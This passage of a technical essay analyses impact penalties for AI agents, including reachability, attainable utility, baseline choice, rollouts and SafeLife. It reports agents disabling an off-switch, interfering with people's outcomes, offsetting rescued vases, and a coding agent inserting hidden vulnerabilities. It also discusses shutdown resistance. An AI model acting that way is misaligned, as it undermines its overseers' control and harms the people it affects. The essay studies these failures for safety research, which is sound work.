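The relative reachability penalty still doesn't grow in proportion to the number of vases broken. In a world with two vases, Krakovna and colleagues find that breaking one gives a penalty of ½ when γ_r = 1. By the same formula, breaking both gives ¾. In general, breaking k vases gives 1 − 2^(−k), because each breakage halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only about twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states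 by how much people value being able to reach them, which could correct the problem, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of n auxiliary rewards:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

Here Vᵢ(s) is the largest total discounted reward of kind i that the agent could get starting from s. If each auxiliary reward gives 1 for the first arrival in one particular state, Vᵢ is that state's reachability, and the measure differs from relative reachability only by counting increases as well as decreases. If each vase instead has its own auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it is whole, the penalty counts vases properly, because every breakage adds the same amount.

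Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, applies this idea to actions:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

total reward = r(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a and then pursuing auxiliary reward i as well as possible. Dividing by the total value after a no-op keeps the penalty on a similar scale whatever the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as β.

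Turner and colleagues penalise increases in an agent's abilities as well as decreases. This seems odd, since nobody minds a robot becoming better at its job, but an agent that stops people from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on decreases alone doesn't discourage the agent from stopping them. In their tests, an agent with a decrease-only penalty disabled its off-switch even though it could simulate the consequences.

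In a noisy world, this penalty can fail to make an agent cautious about a gamble whose possible gain is as large as its possible loss, because it averages over outcomes before taking the difference. Suppose a factory's only machine runs at half speed, and an overhaul would either bring it to full speed or wreck it, with equal probability. If the auxiliary reward is proportional to output, its expected value is the same with and without the overhaul, so the penalty is 0. The formula of Krakovna and colleagues compares the state that actually results with the baseline, so it would show a large change either way.

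### Reaching a state and keeping it

Reachability is calculated only up to the agent's arrival in a state, while the preservation reward continues for as long as the agent stays there. Krakovna and colleagues offer a proof that the two are equivalent, in that a state's reachability equals the largest discounted share of time the agent could spend in it. But the proof assumes that the agent is in the state at every step after it arrives, which is true only if the agent can stay there with certainty.

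Alice can keep her antique clock on the wall, where it may break, or send it away for maintenance. When the clock is working on the wall, that state has reachability 1, because the agent is already there. But with a discount of 0.8 and a breakage rate of 0.1 per step, the largest discounted share of time the agent can spend there is 0.71. The two values differ because reachability measures whether the agent can get to a state, not whether it can stay there.

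### What γ_r counts as damage

Suppose a broken vase has a probability of 0.001 per step of being made whole, because a neighbour who mends china sometimes drops in. The robot can do nothing to hurry this along. The reachability of the intact vase is then

0.001γ_r / (1 − 0.999γ_r)

The table compares the unreachability penalty for breaking the vase with the penalty for merely standing three steps from the starting position.

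| γ_r | Reachability of the intact vase | Penalty for breaking it | Penalty for standing three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.271 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.910 | 0.030 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At γ_r = 1 the penalty for the breakage is 0, even though the neighbour takes 1,000 steps to come on average, and it would still be 0 if she took a million. A rule that penalises only irreversible changes penalises very few changes when outcomes are random, because very few are irreversible in the strict sense that the chance of ever returning to the earlier state is 0.

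At γ_r = 0.5, by contrast, the penalty for walking three steps is nearly as large as the one for breaking the vase, so a penalty heavy enough to protect the vase would also keep the robot where it started.

γ_r has to fit the time that recovery takes in a particular world, and a world with several kinds of damage may not have one value that suits them all. Moving γ_r closer to 1 raises the ratio of the breakage penalty to the walk penalty, from 31 at γ_r = 0.99 to 167 at 0.999, and the ratio approaches 333 as γ_r approaches 1. But both penalties also shrink towards 0. At γ_r = 0.99999 the breakage gives a penalty of only about 0.01. Raising β a hundredfold to compensate would also raise the penalty for truly irreversible changes a hundredfold, since those still score 1. The robot would then protect vases that a neighbour might mend, but it would also refuse to break eggs for an omelette.

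The penalty also depends on the agent's own skill. A robot that can mend a vase in five steps receives a penalty of only 0.049 for breaking it at γ_r = 0.99. *Low impact agency* points out more generally that an agent with enough power can do drastic things and still keep its ability to reach other states. The vase's owner may not be able to mend it, but these measures don't take that into account. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that such penalties consider only the agent's own future abilities, and propose adding other people's expected returns to the agent's reward. This requires some idea of what those people want, which reachability was supposed to make unnecessary.

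Learning the penalty from experience can make noise a much bigger problem. In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent treats every transition it has seen as a step it can repeat at will, which they acknowledge assumes a deterministic world. If such an agent once saw the neighbour mend the vase, it would record the intact vase as one step away, and the penalty for breaking the vase would fall from 0.91 to 0.01 at γ_r = 0.99. Turner and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 by default, which replaces each old estimate with the latest result. This works when every action has one outcome, but when outcomes vary, the estimate depends on whatever happened last.

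### The parameter sweep

Turner and colleagues tested how the discount and other settings affect an agent that learns its penalty without a model of the world. Their defaults were γ = 0.996, λ = 0.67 and 30 auxiliary rewards, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. The most informative test was much like Box, with a crate the agent could push into a corner on its way to a goal.

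When γ was low, the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving, because random auxiliary rewards differ from square to square and a low γ makes a square's value depend mostly on the squares nearby. If the agent can undo a move on the next step and no reward is negative, the values of the two squares differ by at most a fraction 1 − γ of the larger value. This limit is 0.4% at γ = 0.996 and 50% at γ = 0.5. It doesn't apply to pushing a crate into a corner, because the agent can't undo that.

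The agent performed best in the crate test when γ was near its default value, and worse as γ got closer to 1. This decline occurred because the agent's training budget was limited, so an agent that could calculate the values exactly would avoid it. Noise would probably make the decline worse, because the agent would also need to sample each action repeatedly.

Finishing the task ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to 0, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly λ and the net reward is 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting. The agent never goes to the goal if λ is above 1, and it begins to cause side effects if λ is too small. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later found that one random reward could be enough in four tasks from SafeLife, a set of much larger and more chaotic gridworlds.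 Random rewards work because an agent that wrecks its surroundings makes most goals harder to achieve, so preserving its ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to protect the one people had in mind.

The sweep does not separate two effects of lowering γ. The learning rule uses the same γ to plan the task and to value the auxiliary rewards, so lowering it both makes the agent short-sighted and changes the definition of damage. Krakovna and colleagues define γ_r separately, and the clock example shows why this is useful.

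### A short-sighted agent and the clock

Suppose a robot takes charge of Alice's clock, and its only task is to keep its unreachability penalty low. The baseline is the starting state, with the clock working on the wall, and the breakage rate is again ε = 0.1. The penalty is 0 while the clock is on the wall, 1 − γ_r while it is in the workshop, and 1 once it is broken.

With a planning discount of γ = 0.8, the robot maintains the clock if the penalty for a step in the workshop is less than 0.64 times the penalty for a step with a broken clock. It therefore maintains when γ_r is above about 0.36. When γ_r is lower it holds, leaving the clock on the wall until it breaks. At γ_r = 0.9 the expected discounted penalty is 0.22 for maintaining and 1.43 for holding. At γ_r = 0.3 the penalty for maintaining rises to 1.56, so the robot holds.

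At γ_r = 0, every state except the baseline scores 1, so the robot behaves as it would under the preservation reward and fails in the same way. Raising γ_r gradually shifts the penalty from treating every departure alike to counting only permanent loss. A designer can raise γ_r without making the robot more patient, which helps when patience takes a lot of training to learn.

How high γ_r must be depends on both the noise and the planning discount:

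| Planning discount γ | Breakage rate ε | Maintains when γ_r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.991 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0 (any value works) |

Relative reachability does slightly better in the first case, with a threshold of about 0.23. A broken clock can't go to the workshop and come back either, so breaking it closes off more states than a visit to the workshop does.

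With γ_r = 1 the robot maintains the clock in every row, because the workshop then incurs no penalty. That works only because nobody in this world ever mends a broken clock. If the neighbour might mend it one day, both penalties are 0 at γ_r = 1 and the robot has no reason to prefer either action.

A reachability penalty also helps with the irrigation pipe, which cracks as soon as the robot drives over it but wets the garden only from step 3. If nobody can mend the pipe, the starting state becomes unreachable when the pipe cracks. With a weight of 1, and γ_r close enough to 1 that the robot's own movements barely affect the penalty, the robot drives around the pipe whenever γ is above about 0.5. This is the same threshold as with a penalty on the crack itself, but here the designer doesn't need to know that cracks cause leaks. The robot does need a model in which pipes crack and stay cracked,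 and with a γ of 0.4 it would still drive over the pipe.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. In their setup, the agent acts as if its current task may end at any step, with probability 1 − γ, and be followed by a new one. The new task is to reach a goal state, which is equally likely to be any state. The extra reward at each step is proportional to the average of E[γ^N] over these goals, where N is the number of steps to the goal. This is the average reachability of all states, with γ in place of γ_r. A designer who uses this reward therefore can't set the two discounts separately, although that was possible for the clock.

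A plain reward for future abilities would make the agent prevent changes it did not cause, so Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents head for the goal, and the reward arrives only when the slower one reaches it. The reward therefore becomes the average of E[γ^max(N, N′)], where N and N′ are the numbers of steps taken by the agent and the reference agent. In a deterministic world, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. With the exact method, the agent caused no side effects in Box or in a two-box version of the puzzle Sokoban, while agents rewarded for reversibility caused one and two per episode, respectively. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network approximation caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for the agent rewarded for reversibility.

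Krakovna and colleagues proved that doing nothing earns the highest possible future-task reward in deterministic worlds, but this can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the only future task is to get upstairs, and γ = 0.9. The robot is standing by a lift that takes it up with probability ½ at each step. The stairs are two steps away, and from the foot of the stairs the robot can always get upstairs in one step. If the robot does nothing, it and the reference agent both depend on the lift, so the reward depends on the later of two independent arrivals and has an expected value of 0.765. If the robot has walked to the stairs, the reward depends only on when the reference agent arrives, and the expected value rises to 0.818. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the lift, although no task required it to and waiting there did no damage.

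Relative reachability gives no such reason, because it calculates the reachability of upstairs separately for each position. A robot that stays by the lift loses no reachability compared with a baseline in the same place. The two methods are therefore no longer equivalent when travel times are random.

Krakovna and colleagues propose dealing with noise by using the same random events for the agent and the reference. In the example, both lifts would then arrive together, the value of waiting would rise to 0.818 and the robot would have no reason to move. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it elsewhere, because a robot in a real building can't observe when the lift would have come for a copy of itself.

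### Setting the weight from data

All these penalties leave the designer to choose β or λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2026, adjusts the weight after every decision instead. It keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as weaker language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a designated baseline action. After each decision the weight changes by

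λ ← λ + η · (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of loss the designer will accept, and η is a step size. A harmful action makes the agent more cautious, and each harmless one makes it slightly less so.

The guarantee concerns the average loss. After T decisions it is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. Suppose losses are either 0 or 1, α = 0.05, η = 0.3, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 3. The agent can then exceed its allowance by at most 11 violations in total, however long it runs. The bound on the average is 16% after 100 decisions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of states, including one chosen by an adversary, so noisy transitions don't weaken it. If reports of losses contain random errors that average out, the bound gains a term that shrinks with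 the square root of T and holds with high probability. If reports can arrive up to D decisions late, the agent may commit up to D more violations.

Experimental results came close to the targets. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on 300 real software problems and received secret instructions to insert a vulnerability in about half of them. Without the penalty, 55% of the chosen patches contained a vulnerability. With a target of 5%, 5.0% did, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, not far above the 12.0% for the most cautious choice. In a gridworld where the risk of harming animals changed with the seasons, the adjusted weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed weight with nearly the same rate of harm.

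The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that somebody observes the losses. In the clock's world, the obvious baseline is to do nothing, but that means holding the clock, which breaks it. The designer would have to choose maintenance as the baseline, and would therefore need to know already which action is safe.

A bound on the average also offers little protection for something that can break only once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, but the problem also arises with an ordinary clock. If the loss counts only the moment of breakage, breaking the clock on the hundredth step is one violation in a hundred decisions, which meets a target of 1%. If the loss counts every step on which the clock is broken, every later action incurs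 a loss, and the guarantee no longer applies.

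## Choosing the baseline in a world that changes by itself

The robot maintained Alice's clock because its penalty compared every later state with the starting one, in which the clock was working on the wall. Suppose the penalty had instead compared each state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. A neglected clock that breaks with probability 0.1 per step has a 65% chance of being broken after ten steps. Letting the clock break would match this baseline, so the robot would have no reason to send it for maintenance.

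### Three baselines and what they assume

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing in that step.

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have arranged the state itself, as the preservation argument does. The inaction baseline assumes that people have set up processes, such as deliveries and heating, that will turn out well if the agent doesn't interfere. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, so that the world after each action is again a sensible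 point of comparison. This last assumption is strong, and it fails if the agent breaks something and nobody notices, because the stepwise baseline then includes the breakage from the next step on.

### Interference and offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld for each of the two main ways a baseline can go wrong. In Sushi, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after every action, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

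With a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent removed the sushi before the person could eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible and makes many states unreachable that were reachable at the start. The agent can avoid the penalty for this by preventing the meal, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The other two baselines already include the person eating the sushi, so the agent had no reason to step in.

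In Conveyor-belt Vase, a belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Under the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

The scores below are on a scale where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the test was built to detect.

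| Baseline | Sushi | Conveyor-belt Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with relative reachability or attainable utility | Works |
| Inaction | Close to 1 | 0 with discounted reachability; works with undiscounted reachability that counts only losses |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 | Works |

The discount matters in Vase because the agent could still break the rescued vase. If that would take four steps, the baseline state has a reachability of 0.99⁴ at γ_r = 0.99, and the unreachability penalty is about 0.04 per step. Even this small penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back, because it has already collected its reward and loses nothing by doing so. Lowering the penalty weight β therefore doesn't help. At γ_r = 1 the baseline state is fully reachable, so the penalty is 0 and there is nothing to offset. Attainable utility and the versions of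 reachability that count gains as well as losses generally led to offsetting under this baseline. Discounted attainable utility that counted only losses sometimes avoided it, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete learning.

So setting γ_r = 1 prevents offsetting in this world, but it also removes the penalty for breaking a vase that a neighbour might eventually mend. A designer who wants the inaction baseline in a noisy world has to choose between allowing offsetting and leaving such damage unpenalised.

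The starting-state baseline with plain unreachability did not cause interference in Sushi, but only because the agent cannot restore the starting state there. The penalty is therefore always 1 and gives the agent no reason to interfere. Victoria Krakovna described this as an artefact of the gridworld in an interview on the research podcast AXRP. By then she was also less keen on the Vase test. In its first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward, which suggests that the reward was at fault as well as the baseline.

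### When the agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including the useful ones. The agent that opens the front door, letting in wind that will knock over a vase, has no reason to close the door again. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's posting name) gives an example with higher stakes. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and will then keep going at a constant speed unless the agent acts. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Under a forward-looking penalty, the agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for doing it and may be penalised for stopping.

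The inaction baseline handles this case correctly, because if the car had never set off, it would have hit nobody. Vika therefore recommends this baseline, together with a task reward in every state where the task remains done. In the Vase world, the agent would get a reward for each step the vase is whole, which gives it a reason to leave the vase off the belt.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no final state to reward. And an agent that goes on collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo. This seems the right distinction, but somebody would have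 to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state.

*Low impact agency* describes another penalty that allows offsetting. At each step, the penalty is γ times the new distance from the baseline, minus the old distance. If the agent starts at the baseline, the discounted penalties sum to γᵀ times the final distance, where T is the length of the task. Opening a door and closing it again therefore adds no penalty overall. But discounting also shrinks the penalty for any side effects that remain at the end. After 20 steps, γᵀ is 0.12 at γ = 0.9 and about one in a million at γ = 0.5, so a short-sighted agent has almost no reason to undo its side effects.

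Both inaction baselines also work only if doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, this agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues note that using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't necessarily help, since the agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. For a system that produces text, *Low impact agency* suggests an empty output as the no-op. That is harmless in a conversation, but may not be when the system is halfway through changing a database. A designer can instead specify a safe action as the baseline, as in the 2026 method that adjusts the penalty weight after every decision.

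### Looking ahead with rollouts

A stepwise penalty based only on the next state misses delayed damage. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what follows if the agent does nothing from some state onward. The penalty compares a rollout from the state after the agent's action with a rollout from the state after a no-op. If the action puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second.

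Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single date, nine steps into the task in their experiments, so they miss effects that appear later. Krakovna and colleagues add up the whole rollout:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(sₖ), summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s, and V is the reachability of some state or the value of some auxiliary reward. If the action lowers V by 1 from step k onward, RV drops by γᵏ. Damage that becomes unavoidable ten steps later therefore counts 0.90 times as much as immediate damage at γ = 0.99, but only 0.001 times as much at γ = 0.5. Rollouts include delayed effects in the penalty but discount them, so a low γ can still make them too small to matter.

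In a deterministic world there is a shortcut. If I(s) is the state that follows a no-op in s, the definition implies

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · V(s) + γ · RV(I(s))

(The published version has an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, apparently by mistake.) When outcomes are random, no single state I(s) exists, but one can replace RV(I(s)) with its average over the possible next states. This works for relative reachability and attainable utility if the designer accepts comparing averages. It doesn't work for unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get from one simulated state to the other, so its average depends on whether the same random events happen in both simulations.

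The definitions of reachability and attainable utility already average over outcomes, so noise does not invalidate them, but the code that estimates them does not average. The reachability estimates treat every observed transition as repeatable, and the attainable-utility estimates keep the highest value seen so far for each state. An agent that once won a lottery would go on valuing a ticket at the full prize. Krakovna and colleagues also left the stepwise baseline out of an experiment with an off-switch, because their rollout code assumed a deterministic world and the experiment's environment was not deterministic.

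Rollouts also have a weakness even without noise, because the simulated agent acts once and then does nothing. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, it can jump but cannot prepare to land. They propose simulating the agent's actual policy instead, which would avoid penalising it for falls it is going to prevent. However, the penalty would then depend on the policy it is supposed to shape.

### Comparing random outcomes

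Suppose a feature of the world flips with probability q, whatever the agent does. A penalty that simulates the world twice, once with the agent's action and once with a no-op, finds a difference if the feature flips in the first simulation and not in the second, or the other way round. If the simulations are independent, the probability is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The agent faces this penalty even when it takes the no-op. The expected penalty for doing nothing is 0.18 at q = 0.1 and 0.5 at q = ½. With 20 independent features and a penalty equal to the largest difference in any of them, doing nothing at q = 0.1 has an expected penalty of 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. *Low impact agency* gives an expected largest difference as one possible measure of impact, which equals this expected penalty if the two outcomes are independent.

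A penalty that was the same for every action would be harmless, but the agent can reduce the penalty caused by randomness. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed a version of Sushi in which a person walks in and eats the sushi with probability 10%. If the agent does nothing, the outcome differs from an independently sampled baseline with probability 0.18. If the agent puts the sushi out of reach, the sushi is certain to remain, and that probability falls to 0.10. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere, even with an inaction baseline. More generally, it can lower the penalty by forcing the more likely outcome. If the penalty counts only losses, the expected penalty is 0.09 for doing nothing and 0 for guarding the sushi.

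The table gives the expected penalty under three ways of comparing, if all that counts is whether the sushi is gone at the end.

| What the agent does | Independent samples | Averages | Same random events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the sushi from the person | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Throws the sushi away | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps it from the person and throws it away with probability 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

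Comparing averages, as Turner and colleagues do, removes the penalty for doing nothing. But it also leaves the last row of the table unpenalised, although the agent there has taken over the person's decision. The average is unchanged because the agent throws the sushi away as often as the person would have eaten it.

Using the same random events in both simulations gives sensible answers in all four rows. This is why Krakovna wanted a comparison with one specific course of events. If the person was going to walk in, the agent should leave the sushi for them, and if not, the agent shouldn't destroy it. Reusing a simulator's random seed works only if each event gets the same random number in both simulations. If the agent's action uses up one extra number, every later event may get a different one, and the samples become independent again.

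### How far more auxiliary rewards help

The factory overhaul that either doubles a machine's speed or wrecks it goes unpenalised when the only auxiliary reward is output. Adding a second auxiliary reward for having a machine that runs at all would penalise the overhaul. The value of that reward falls from 1 to ½, because the machine survives the overhaul only half the time.

With m possible outcomes, m − 1 suitably different auxiliary rewards are enough to detect any change in the outcomes' probabilities. That means two rewards for the machine, but about a million for a world described by 20 yes-or-no features. Random rewards do better than this count suggests, because the gains and losses measured by even one random reward are very unlikely to cancel exactly. If the values of a half-speed, a full-speed and a wrecked machine are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected penalty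 is 0.29 for the overhaul and 0.33 for certain destruction.

Real auxiliary values are probably far from independent. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggests that optimal values are strongly correlated across rewards. If every auxiliary value is twice as high with a full-speed machine as with a half-speed one, and zero with a wrecked one, a penalty based on a hundred rewards misses the overhaul as completely as a penalty based on one. An agent that searches through many plans is also more likely than chance to find one whose averages balance. Adding rewards makes accidental blind spots rarer but gives little protection against a gamble that affects every reward in the same way.

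### Weather, elections and probability distributions

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two courses of events have little in common. Using the same random events in both simulations doesn't prevent this, because the agent's own movement is enough to make them diverge. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a machine that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. A comparison of the two simulated worlds would show different winners, yet nobody would call serving apricots a high-impact action.

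Lindner and colleagues explain that if ordinary movements change the weather, every action looks drastic to an agent penalised for side effects, so a large penalty weight makes it do nothing. A weight small enough to let it move may also let it cause real harm. Better prediction makes the problem worse, since a more capable agent can trace more of the consequences of a small movement. Armstrong and Levinstein had argued that limited prediction can help, because an agent that can't foresee a chaotic outcome will assign that outcome much the same probability whichever action it takes. Lindner and colleagues reply that an agent also needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects, so making it worse at prediction is a poor remedy.

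Comparing probabilities is more promising. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal to turn the system on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system then compares how probable each possible world is if the signal arrived with how probable it is if the signal was blocked. Serving breakfast leaves the odds in a close election about even, so its impact is low. Steering a hurricane into a city has a high impact because it raises the probability of that disaster.

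Since no two worlds are alike atom by atom, they group worlds by the values of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to measure these precisely, because the system only needs to estimate how its own activity would change their probabilities. One of their penalties is

R = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

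where v runs over all combinations of values. This has a flaw when the variables are numerous. R can't exceed the probability of the likeliest combination. With a hundred independent fair coin-flips as variables, each combination has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ when the system is off. A system could move the world into entirely different combinations and still have an R of about 10⁻³⁰, provided it left the outcome equally unpredictable. The formula would catch a system that forces the world into one configuration, which may be the case they feared most. They add that softer versions of the maximum might work too.

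The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, does not have this flaw. It is 0 for a no-op, 1 for a move into entirely different combinations, and 1 for the machine overhaul. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing state probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, but leave the choice of distance open. However, total variation treats all differences between states as equally large, so moving a chair would count as much as wrecking the machine. No comparison of probabilities detects an agent that takes the sushi and throws it away a tenth of the time, unless the state also records whether the person has eaten.

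Both distributions must also be based on the same moment and the same information. If a forecast made at the start, which is spread over many outcomes, is compared with the single state that eventually occurs, an agent that did nothing will appear to have made the world more predictable. Vika suggests computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction. This meets the condition if it uses enough simulations. Another of her suggestions, to pick one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, would again penalise the agent for doing nothing.

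### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test environment built around these difficulties. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, coloured green, are easily destroyed and have no effect on its reward. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

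To score side effects, SafeLife runs the world for 1,000 more steps after the agent finishes, and does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. For each type of cell, it calculates how often that type occupied each location in each run. The score is the earth-mover distance between these densities, which is the least total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as 0.20, moving it five squares counts as 0.76, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Small displacements therefore add little to the score, unlike under total variation. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which used the score to test its agents, explains that the extra steps let the patterns settle.

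Even after averaging, two runs without any agent differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 steps.

The method also assumes that one long run visits every typical state. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that this holds well enough in SafeLife, where patterns soon settle down or keep regrowing. It would not hold for Alice's clock, which could break for good in one run and survive in the other. Running longer would not remove that difference, so the designer would need many separate runs. And because the score compares average densities at each location, it can miss changes in which cells tend to be alive at the same time.

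Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple starting-state penalty, which charged them for every cell that differed from its initial value, apart from the cells involved in the task. In levels without spawners this helped a little. On the removal task, a penalty weight of 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 76% to 70%. With spawners, the results were very different:

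| Penalty weight | Task completed | Average steps | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The yellow figure of 0.09 without a penalty is only sampling noise. At a weight of 0.5, the agent spent nearly the whole episode destroying yellow cells as they appeared, because they had not been there at the start. This is the same interference as in Sushi, except that here new things to interfere with keep appearing. At 1.5, the agent disturbed almost nothing but also neglected its task. In a separate test where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 7% without protecting the green patterns at all.

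*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested attainable utility preservation, with its stepwise baseline, on a pattern-creation task with spawners. Compared with an agent trained without a penalty, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. But in some levels without spawners, the starting-state penalty protected the green patterns better, as expected where nothing changes by itself.

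The experiment favours the stepwise penalty in noisy worlds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measure deviation differently. The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on. It also remains unclear how many auxiliary rewards are needed in a noisy world. The researchers varied the number from one to eight only in a level without spawners, and were surprised that four or eight did worse than one.

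Both teams trained their agents with γ = 0.97. Wainwright and Eckersley found that higher values made learning difficult, because gains that were expected to be lost later added little to an agent's expected return, while lower values left agents stuck guarding what they had just built. At γ = 0.97, an effect that appears a hundred steps later has about 5% of its undiscounted weight, but SafeLife's score covers a thousand steps after the episode. Discounting may therefore cause part of the remaining damage, and a better baseline would not fix that part.

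## How common and how costly the failures are

How often premise 4 fails depends on which worlds we count, which rewards people might have, and when the observer arrives. With a perfect planner, the premise never fails if the world is noiseless and its state is fully described, or if the observer arrives on the planner's schedule. In worlds with clocks that break slowly, it can fail nearly every time.

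No published study appears to have counted these failures across randomly generated MDPs. The closest is a count by Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that plan with a faulty model and can do worse when they plan further ahead. In random worlds with ten states and two actions, they kept the reward fixed, redrew the transition probabilities many times, and counted how many different policies were best at least once. By the formula they fitted, the number grows smoothly from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99, out of 1,024 possible policies. The best policy therefore depends more on the transition probabilities when the agent is more patient. The count doesn't show whether the best policy for a rewarded state makes that state likely.

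### Counting clocks

In the antique clock example, the preservation reward leads Alice to hold the clock, and so risk breaking it, whenever the breakage rate ε is below 1 − γ. By the same calculation with g in place of γ, holding the clock gives the observer the better chance of seeing it on the wall whenever ε is below 1 − g. The preservation reward therefore leads Alice to choose the policy that gives the observer the worse chance when ε lies between 1 − γ and 1 − g. If breakage rates are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, this happens in a fraction |g − γ| of worlds.

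For an observer who comes very late, g is close to 1 and the share is 1 − γ. The table compares this share with those under two other assumptions about how common each breakage rate is. The last column spreads the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, so each tenfold range gets equal weight.

| Alice's γ | ε uniform from 0 to 1 | ε uniform from 0 to 0.1 | Equal weight to each tenfold range |
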